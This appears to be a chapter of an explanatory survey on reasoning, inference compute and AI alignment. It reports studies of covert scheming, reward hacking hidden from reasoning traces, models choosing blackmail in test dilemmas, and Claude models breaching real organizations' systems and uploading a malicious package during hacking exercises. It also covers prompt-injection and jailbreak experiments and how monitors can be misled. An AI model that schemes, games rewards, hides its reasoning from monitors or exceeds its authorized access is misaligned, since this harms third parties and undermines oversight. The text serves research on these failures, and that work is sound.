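Deliberative alignment can also teach models not to deceive the people they work for. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint study with OpenAI, which trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about general rules against scheming. The study measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

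*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions across 26 tests fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent after training that targeted only one type of covert behavior. Most of the tests were quite unlike the training. The 13.0 percent already reflects ordinary safety training because the team started from the versions of the models that customers use, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*

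Some covert behavior remained, and the true rate may be higher than the measured rate because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in them, but acts covertly in 4 percent of the others. Its measured rate would be 0.4 percent, but its rate in real use could be 4 percent.

Unsafe behavior can also come from earlier stages of training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that some of the unsafe behavior that survives deliberative alignment comes from the base model, the network before safety training.

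### More reasoning against hostile inputs

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of o1-preview and o1-mini fixed and varied only how much the models reasoned. They did not train the models to resist the attacks in the study.

Many of the tests used an unambiguous rule. The model had to solve a math problem and ignore everything inside a marked section of its input. An attacker controlled that section and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. In some tests, the section contained many examples of the wrong behavior. In others, a second language model revised the attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

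More reasoning made most of these attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. The same happened when the researchers planted instructions in web pages the model was reading. When the model was doing very little reasoning, though, a small increase sometimes helped the attacker, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the instruction to multiply by 7.

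Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
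| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest. That helps more against casual misuse than against persistent attackers. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 22.6 chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Larger training runs have not brought a similar benefit. Zaremba and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which models trained with more computation tended to be easier to jailbreak.

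### When more reasoning did not help

More reasoning did little to prevent harmful answers when the rules were ambiguous. In one set of tests, a language model rewrote harmful requests to remove any sign of bad intent. A question about avoiding detection while planning something harmful could become a general question about online privacy. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. But the target model's answers often followed its own rules, and even people disagreed about which answers were harmful.

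Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the rules to the law. More time helps the judge apply a clear law correctly, but it doesn't settle what the law should be. The model also has to know the rules and tell its instructions from other text in its input, and the experiments don't show that more reasoning provides either ability.

Attackers can also target the reasoning. One prompt made models reason less, which left o1-mini much more vulnerable and o1-preview somewhat more vulnerable. Developers can watch for unusually short traces, but long ones can be a problem too. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5 percent of traces than on those of median length. The researchers suspect that the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that a model's longest traces are its least consistent.

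### Familiar parts

Extra reasoning also helped much less against images altered in ways that are hard for people to notice but make a model misidentify what it sees. A version of o1 that could process images got 46 percent of them wrong with little reasoning and 39 percent wrong with the most reasoning.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that extra computation at inference helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. For example, a rule such as "ignore small changes to the image" doesn't help a model that can't follow instructions when the image contains such changes.

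They tested this with three related models that process images and text. One had no training on attacked images, one had light training and one had heavy training. The models scored 0, 23 and 61 percent, respectively, on a test with questions about attacked images.

In one experiment, an attack program with access to the model's weights kept adjusting an image until the model gave a wrong answer about an object's shape, color or texture. The researchers told the model to trust the accompanying text, which repeated the right answer up to five times. The table shows the average number of rounds of adjustment the attack needed.

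| Training on attacked images | Small changes: no instruction | Small changes: five repeats | Large changes: no instruction | Large changes: five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | Attack failed | Attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The repeated text more than doubled the work needed to fool the heavily trained model with large changes, and raised it by about a fifth for the untrained one. McDonald and colleagues also argue that the lightly trained model benefits more from the repeated text when the changes are smaller, because the image stays closer to the training data. The model gained 8.4 rounds with small changes and 2.5 with large ones, but these are proportional gains of 45 and 37 percent, and the averages for small changes are uncertain by about seven rounds. The evidence that training matters is therefore stronger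 than the evidence that the size of the change matters.

Repeating a sentence is extra computation only in a loose sense, because the model reads more text but doesn't reason. Another experiment tested written reasoning on 200 images that attackers had prepared against other models. Each question had 30 possible answers, and the table shows percent accuracy first without reasoning, then with it.

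| Training on attacked images | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| Light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Heavy | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |

Only the two models with special training had statistically significant gains on altered images. This doesn't establish that their gains were larger, since the untrained model gained on 13 images and the lightly trained one on 19. The pattern is clearer in the share of errors that reasoning removed on altered images, which was about 10 percent for the untrained model, 22 percent for the lightly trained one and 29 percent for the heavily trained one. Size didn't substitute for this training, as two much larger models without it, with 72 and 90 billion weights, gained only 5.0 and 0.5 points.

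The researchers then tested a reasoning model that could write thousands of tokens about each image. It gained little on altered images until they retrained the part of the network that processes images. For one image, the correct answer was a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its trace, while the original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered wrongly.

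The bound of Liang and colleagues similarly guarantees a good final answer only if each step is familiar. KataGo's search also worked better against some attacks after retraining on similar ones. But such training lowered scores on original images. With reasoning, the model without it scored 82.0 percent and the heavily trained one 72.5, so McDonald and colleagues recommend the training mainly for models used in security.

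### Learning the reasons for the rules

When a rule doesn't fit a situation its author never imagined, a model that knows the reason for the rule may still be able to work out what to do. In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company moved from a simple list of principles toward teaching the model how to think. The new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

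Anthropic has since tested whether training on reasons generalizes further than training on examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the harmful option.

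| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens of training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The model made the right choice in every example of the similar dilemmas. Adding ethical reasoning made the training much more effective, and the results were similar when each version had the same number of examples.

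The advice examples were much less like the test, in which the model itself has to act. In the examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19 percent.

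Low rates of misbehavior on a familiar test can hide this difference. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Even a change of name can affect behavior, as in one scenario where Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

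The researchers turned off Claude's separate reasoning trace for all these sets of examples, so the benefit didn't depend on one. But the models could still explain their choices in ordinary output, and such text can guide an action just as a trace can. In one example after the advice training, the model listed five options and rejected blackmail before acting. The experiment therefore shows that reasons in the training data help, but not how much of the benefit was in the weights and how much came from writing the reasons out again.

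The reasons a model is given can also change what it learns from identical examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them on behavior. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes two models that learned the same preferences about cheese. One had read documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, while the other's documents attributed them to affordability. The first then favored pro-American policies, and the second preferred affordable products in areas such as art and fashion. A good explanation can spread good behavior to new situations, but bad behavior could spread just as widely if the explanation is bad.

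Examples without long explanations can also generalize. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved alignment broadly. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises improved behavior in the dilemmas, although the exercises never required the tools. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates or public datasets, and nearly matched the alignment scores of Anthropic's production models. Because this was the best of more than 50 attempts, it may work less well in new situations than it did on the tests.

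### Reasoning a way around a rule

Reasoning can also lead a model to break a rule it would otherwise have followed. Some reasoning models invent an innocent purpose for a harmful request, even when nobody has tried to trick them. A model asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details may assume the user is a security professional testing a store's defenses, and then help.

Claude's traces in the blackmail scenario contain a similar step. In a typical trace from before the advice training, the model noted that using someone's affair as leverage could be blackmail, called it "an ethical gray area", and went ahead because it considered its assigned goal so important. After the training, the model considered the same option and rejected it. It weighed the goal against the harm both times, so the ability to reason about ethics doesn't explain the different decisions.

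Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Deliberative Alignment* that deliberative alignment may help a model with good aims avoid mistakes in applying its rules, but a model with bad aims could use the same reasoning to do the wrong thing more effectively. He adds that the training might reinforce early errors, because models both write and judge the examples. People check the results afterwards, but only for problems they can recognize.

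Vague rules make it easier to reason toward an exception. Suppose a rule forbids a kind of help "without a legitimate purpose", and a model considers ten possible purposes, with a 5 percent chance of accepting each. If these chances are independent, the model makes an exception about 40 percent of the time ($1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$), compared with 5 percent if it considers only one purpose. If the rule allows no exceptions, considering more purposes makes no difference as long as the model keeps treating the rule as absolute.

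*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that giving models extensive safety codes reduced harmful answers inconsistently and made the models less helpful. Training on simple rules with worked cases produced safer behavior that generalized better, with fewer unnecessary refusals. The cases can show how a short rule applies without listing every situation.

Some risks come from letting people see the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, as long as their reasoning traces stayed hidden. When attackers could read the traces, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model may write harmful details in its trace before it decides to refuse, and a longer trace gives it more chances to do so. Wang, Tang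 and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, try to avoid this by training the benefits of safety reasoning into the weights, so the model doesn't have to write the reasoning out.

*Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that the usual way of training models to reason about rules also ties memorized rules too closely to refusing. Its alternative lets the model decide when to look up the rules, and adjusts reinforcement learning so that the model doesn't look them up too often. This method performed better overall than the others in the study. It could also make rules easier to change, since a developer could edit the document the model looks up instead of retraining the model.

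## Which kind of competence matters more for alignment

Reasoning can help a model follow a rule or find a way around it, so extra inference-time computation can help or harm alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Beren Millidge argued that amortized competence is the safer kind. A direct optimizer looks for whatever scores best, so with enough computation it may behave in ways it never has before. An amortized optimizer responds to a new situation much as it learned to respond to similar ones, so its behavior should be easier to predict. Each step of this argument is open to objections, including some raised by Millidge's readers.

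### Staying close to past behavior

An ideal search over every possible action can depart without limit from past behavior, but most real systems search around a learned policy, which keeps them closer to it. Best-of-16 sampling, for example, can make an answer at most 16 times more likely than it would be in a single sample. New behavior can also be what people want. A planner that routes around a closed bridge does something new because its goal has stayed the same. People can predict that Stockfish will beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will play. The danger Millidge describes arises when the goal is wrong, because a strong search will then find new ways to pursue it.

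Millidge expects an amortized system to stay near its training data because it learns the distribution of solutions in that data, and current networks can't generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from it. This limit makes the system safer but also less useful. If someone asks a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to solve alignment, a better model would only write a better imitation of what people today would guess, because no such book exists in its data.

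But familiar behavior can have unfamiliar consequences. The courier with memorized routes drives to the closed bridge exactly as it did the day before.

Millidge also argues that if unsafe behavior is rare in the training data, more computation should make an amortized system safer, because the system will match the data more closely. This argument is strongest for a system that imitates a fixed set of good examples. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own data. One commenter pointed out that more computation lets the system try more things, so it may find the same unwanted solutions that a search would have found. If those solutions score well, training makes them more common. Removing them from the data could be as hard as blocking them in a search.

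Millidge's claim about forecasting rests on the smooth scaling curves for familiar data, which a commenter doubted would predict behavior on unfamiliar data. Some arithmetic shows how little such curves can guarantee. If a network is wrong on a share $e$ of all training inputs, and one kind of situation makes up a share $q$ of them, then its error rate in that situation can be as high as

$$\min\left(1,\frac{e}{q}\right)$$

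A network with a 1 percent overall error rate could be wrong every time in a situation that makes up 0.1 percent of its training inputs. Developers would have to cut the overall rate to 0.01 percent to guarantee an error rate of at most 10 percent in that situation. No error rate on the training inputs, even zero, guarantees anything about how the network will behave in a situation absent from training.

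Finally, the argument assumes that an amortized system doesn't contain a direct optimizer. Millidge acknowledged that the best learned function for some problems might be a search, but thought this would be difficult for networks that run a fixed number of steps and can't loop. Commenters answered that nobody knows what kind of network a search requires, and that language models do loop when they read their own output. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan, but it carried information from one move to the next, so it isn't the kind of network Millidge had in mind.

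### Why training might favor search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already argued that training may produce networks that search. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They call a network that training has turned into an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, which is the score the training algorithm uses.

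They give a simple model of when learned search pays off. Suppose a system will meet $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs completely different behavior. Training can apply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of behaviors still under consideration. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up, and spread the rest evenly over the $N$ situations. The best amount of search is then

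$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

For example, suppose $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$, so that each additional bit of search is harder to learn than the one before. Training can then produce at most 100 bits of search.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with the best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
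| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Preparing for each kind of situation during training works almost as well as building a search when there are few kinds, but far worse when there are many. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that situations don't overlap matters a great deal here, because real situations do. The chess networks, for instance, followed most of the rules on strange boards without needing search.

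A search procedure may also be simpler to store than the behavior it produces. A program that can find a route through any maze is shorter than the full directions through one long maze. Training that favors simple networks might therefore produce the search program even if the training data included only one maze.

Other pressures work against learned search. A penalty on running time favors rules worked out in advance. A half-built search may also be useless, so a training algorithm that improves the weights in small steps might never reach a complete one. Memory, however, makes search easier because a network can store partial results, and a reasoning trace gives a language model this kind of memory. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the pressure toward learned search by programming a search themselves, or by training separate systems on narrow tasks.

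Their main worry is that such a network could have the wrong goal. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. If the doors are later blue and some other objects are red, the agent may navigate skillfully to the red objects. They expect a network that searches to pursue its goal more reliably in a new situation than a network of fixed habits, because it works out its actions from that goal. They assume that search leads to coherent goals, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

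### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even without a programmed search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places the agents could reach, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

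In goal misgeneralization, an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but the goal it appears to pursue is no longer the intended one. To separate this from ordinary incompetence, researchers compared how well an agent's path fit two explanations, that it was pursuing some goal or that it was following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7 percent for an agent that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point.

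Some agents reach a misplaced coin by accident, so raw success rates can make them look better than they are. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.50 percent of the time, and an agent trained with the coin always on the right did only 3.63 percent better. The paper suggests that this small lead may come from avoiding monsters, lava and places where an agent can get stuck.

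Langosco and colleagues found the same problem when location could not mislead the agent. They trained it to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to get there. If the researchers had wanted it to seek lines, this was the wrong choice, but the agent could not have learned that from the training reward.

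Another test compared the CoinRun agent's policy with its value function. The value function gave its highest estimates at the wall where the coin used to be, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the value function rated highest.

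A planner that searched for states with the highest estimated value would presumably have stopped at the wall, while the policy ran past it. The same training had produced two different wrong goals, and which one the agent pursued would depend on whether it searched or acted directly from its policy.

These agents were plain feed-forward networks, and Langosco and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't show learned search. That makes the result awkward for Millidge's argument, because the agent failed by staying close to its past behavior and running to the right as it always had.

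### Whether ability carries further than values

One worry about advanced AI is that its abilities may carry over to new situations better than its values. Training in CoinRun penalized the agent for jumping poorly in every level, but not for aiming at the end of the level instead of the coin, because the two were in the same place. More training of the same kind would have improved the agent's jumping but left its goal just as ambiguous.

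The same difference can persist after training. A robot that misjudges the weight of a box will drop it and can correct its estimate, but if a robot is pursuing the wrong box, physical feedback won't show that its goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues argue that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents while a capable one can steer toward very bad outcomes. An advanced system might prevent its operators from shutting it down if shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal.

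The best-supported reply is that more varied training can remove the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2 percent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. If an agent that always runs right missed half of the misplaced coins, it would lose about 1 percent of the possible reward in that training, so even a small penalty can change which goal an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

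Variety only helps if it separates the intended goal from the alternatives. The original CoinRun levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Developers can test many features this way in a simple game, but they may not know which ones matter for an AI agent in the real world.

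A second reply is that goals may generalize well when training gives reasons for them. In Anthropic's experiments, training a model to advise users on ethical dilemmas carried over to situations where the model itself had to act. Unlike CoinRun agents, language models also learn from a vast amount of writing about what people value. Millidge hoped that training on suitable data could give amortized systems a broad, approximate sense of human values. But the models in Anthropic's experiments still misbehaved in some tests, and a model with a broad sense of what people value may not act on it.

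The CoinRun experiments show that a model can stay capable out of distribution while pursuing the wrong goal, so testing for ability alone is a poor check on safety. But the evidence so far doesn't show that ability always generalizes further than goals. The chess networks followed the rules better than they played good strategy, and in the larger logic puzzles the ability itself failed.

Programming the goal into a search avoids the ambiguity that training leaves, though people can still write down the wrong goal. A programmer can find and fix such an error, as with Stockfish's goal in Horde. For alignment, whether the goal is written down or learned therefore matters more than whether the system computes its actions in advance or when it acts.

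### Noticing that a situation is new

Reasoning might help here if it lets a system notice that its situation differs from training and stop to ask for help. A network that acts immediately may have no step at which to do so. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), CoinRun agents could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal activity, the agent asked only after making mistakes. That activity didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so a coin in the wrong place did not make it unusual.

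A language model can at least write down that something looks different, but this isn't always enough. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September and analyzed the first three in detail.

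The most serious one involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. The model found a way onto the internet and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning trace.

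To test whether the model could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the trace from the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real at only 1 percent of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation at 72 percent and didn't address the question at 27 percent. Some of the gap may exist because the copies had to answer and the original model did not, but that can't explain the 72 percent of actions where the original model did answer and called the output simulated.

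Anthropic then reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its trace that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. In one run it wrote "proceeding regardless". The model could evidently notice the evidence without acting on it, and reasoning better about whether the systems were real did little to change its behavior.

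More explicit information did work. When the model read a line of output saying that the target was on the public internet, it never used the original upload route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic also tried inserting a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. A long trace can therefore weaken an instruction by surrounding it with the model's earlier decisions.

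In another incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that the model was on a complete replica of it. It later realized its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its error was about what it had permission to do, so not all the incidents happened because a model failed to recognize that its target was real.

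These incidents show that a model able to recognize an unfamiliar situation can still explain away the evidence in its reasoning. They can't establish whether immediate answers would have been safer, because Anthropic didn't run the same models without reasoning.

### Reading the reasoning

Even when a model's written reasoning goes wrong, an overseer may be able to read it and intervene. This is an advantage over a network that acts without explanation, as long as the written reasoning reflects what leads to the action, and training can weaken that connection.

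In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, for example, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

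As a rough calculation, suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, in line with the features of the answers. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there would be 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. The silent ones would have quadrupled, while the open ones would have fallen by only about 10 percent. The 61 percent drop in suspicious words would have given a monitor a very misleading picture of progress.

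In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking terms stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties doesn't guarantee an honest trace. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody measured this before its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model that can leave a topic out of its trace when instructed might also be able to leave out something a monitor is looking for.

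A reasoning trace can mislead a reader even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In its first account of the hacking incidents, Anthropic concluded from the traces that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After the experiments with edited transcripts, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. Anthropic also tested automated monitors that read the traces after the fact. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

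Future models may also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that departs from the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. If a network does its extra computation internally, an overseer has to interpret its internal activity, just as with a network that answers immediately. Extra inference-time computation therefore offers the advantage of readable reasoning only when the system writes down the steps it depends on.

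### What each form offers an overseer

A network that answers directly can be tested before release with the same amount of computation it will use later, though testers still can't try every input. With search or reasoning, testers also have to choose a compute budget, and a model with compute extrapolation may do much more when a user pays for a larger budget than the one tested.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can reason about whether it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so we can't tell from this test whether they would have stopped on the real internet. Anthropic's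 earlier tests had not included an exercise that combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with no permitted solution.

During use, a programmed search gives the clearest record, because it can list the plans it evaluated and their scores before the system acts. The scores may still be wrong. For example, a log of KataGo's search would have shown a comfortable win while the opponent was surrounding its stones. Written reasoning is easier to understand than a list of scores but less dependable as a record. For a network that acts immediately, the overseer has only its internal activity and its actions. The absence of a representation in that activity can be informative. If researchers had found before release that the CoinRun agent had no representation of a coin, they would have had good reason to doubt that it was pursuing one.

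Monitors that check a model's actions don't depend on its reasoning being honest. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in the incidents. It also found that the cybersecurity filters it uses for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it analyzed in depth. These safeguards were off during the exercises.

An overseer can also limit inference computation itself. Extra inference costs money on every task, so a company can cap it, and heavy users are easier to spot. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference computation, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies. The first systems with human-level ability might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they spread. Stolen weights would also be worth less to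 a thief who couldn't afford to run them.

Limits on training computation become weaker for the same reason. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to identify models that need closer regulation. Forethought offers a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference computation is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

$$\text{effective scale}=\log_{10}(\text{training})+0.7\,\log_{10}(\text{increase in inference})$$

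A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations falls below the threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference computation, its effective scale would be $24+0.7\times4=26.8$, close to that of a model trained with $10^{27}$ operations, though many methods stop improving long before they use that much inference computation. A rule based on inference would also have to regulate how people use a model, which is harder than regulating the model itself. A low cap on reasoning can also make a model less safe as well as less capable, since o1-preview resisted attacks better when it reasoned for longer.

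A failure is easiest to correct when the goal is explicit. A developer can change a planner's goal once, and every later plan will use the new one. To fix a learned goal, a developer has to find examples that distinguish it from the intended one, as the misplaced coins did, and then retrain the model. Writing an instruction is quicker than retraining, but the reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within three turns, so a developer may have to repeat the instruction or enforce it with software outside the model.

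Distillation can undo the advantage of an explicit goal. Forethought describes how developers could alternate extra inference and distillation over many rounds, as DeepMind did with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Each round trains the model's weights to reproduce behavior that a search produced. If the developers later find that the search had the wrong goal, correcting the goal will change the search immediately, but the trained model will keep its old behavior until they retrain it.
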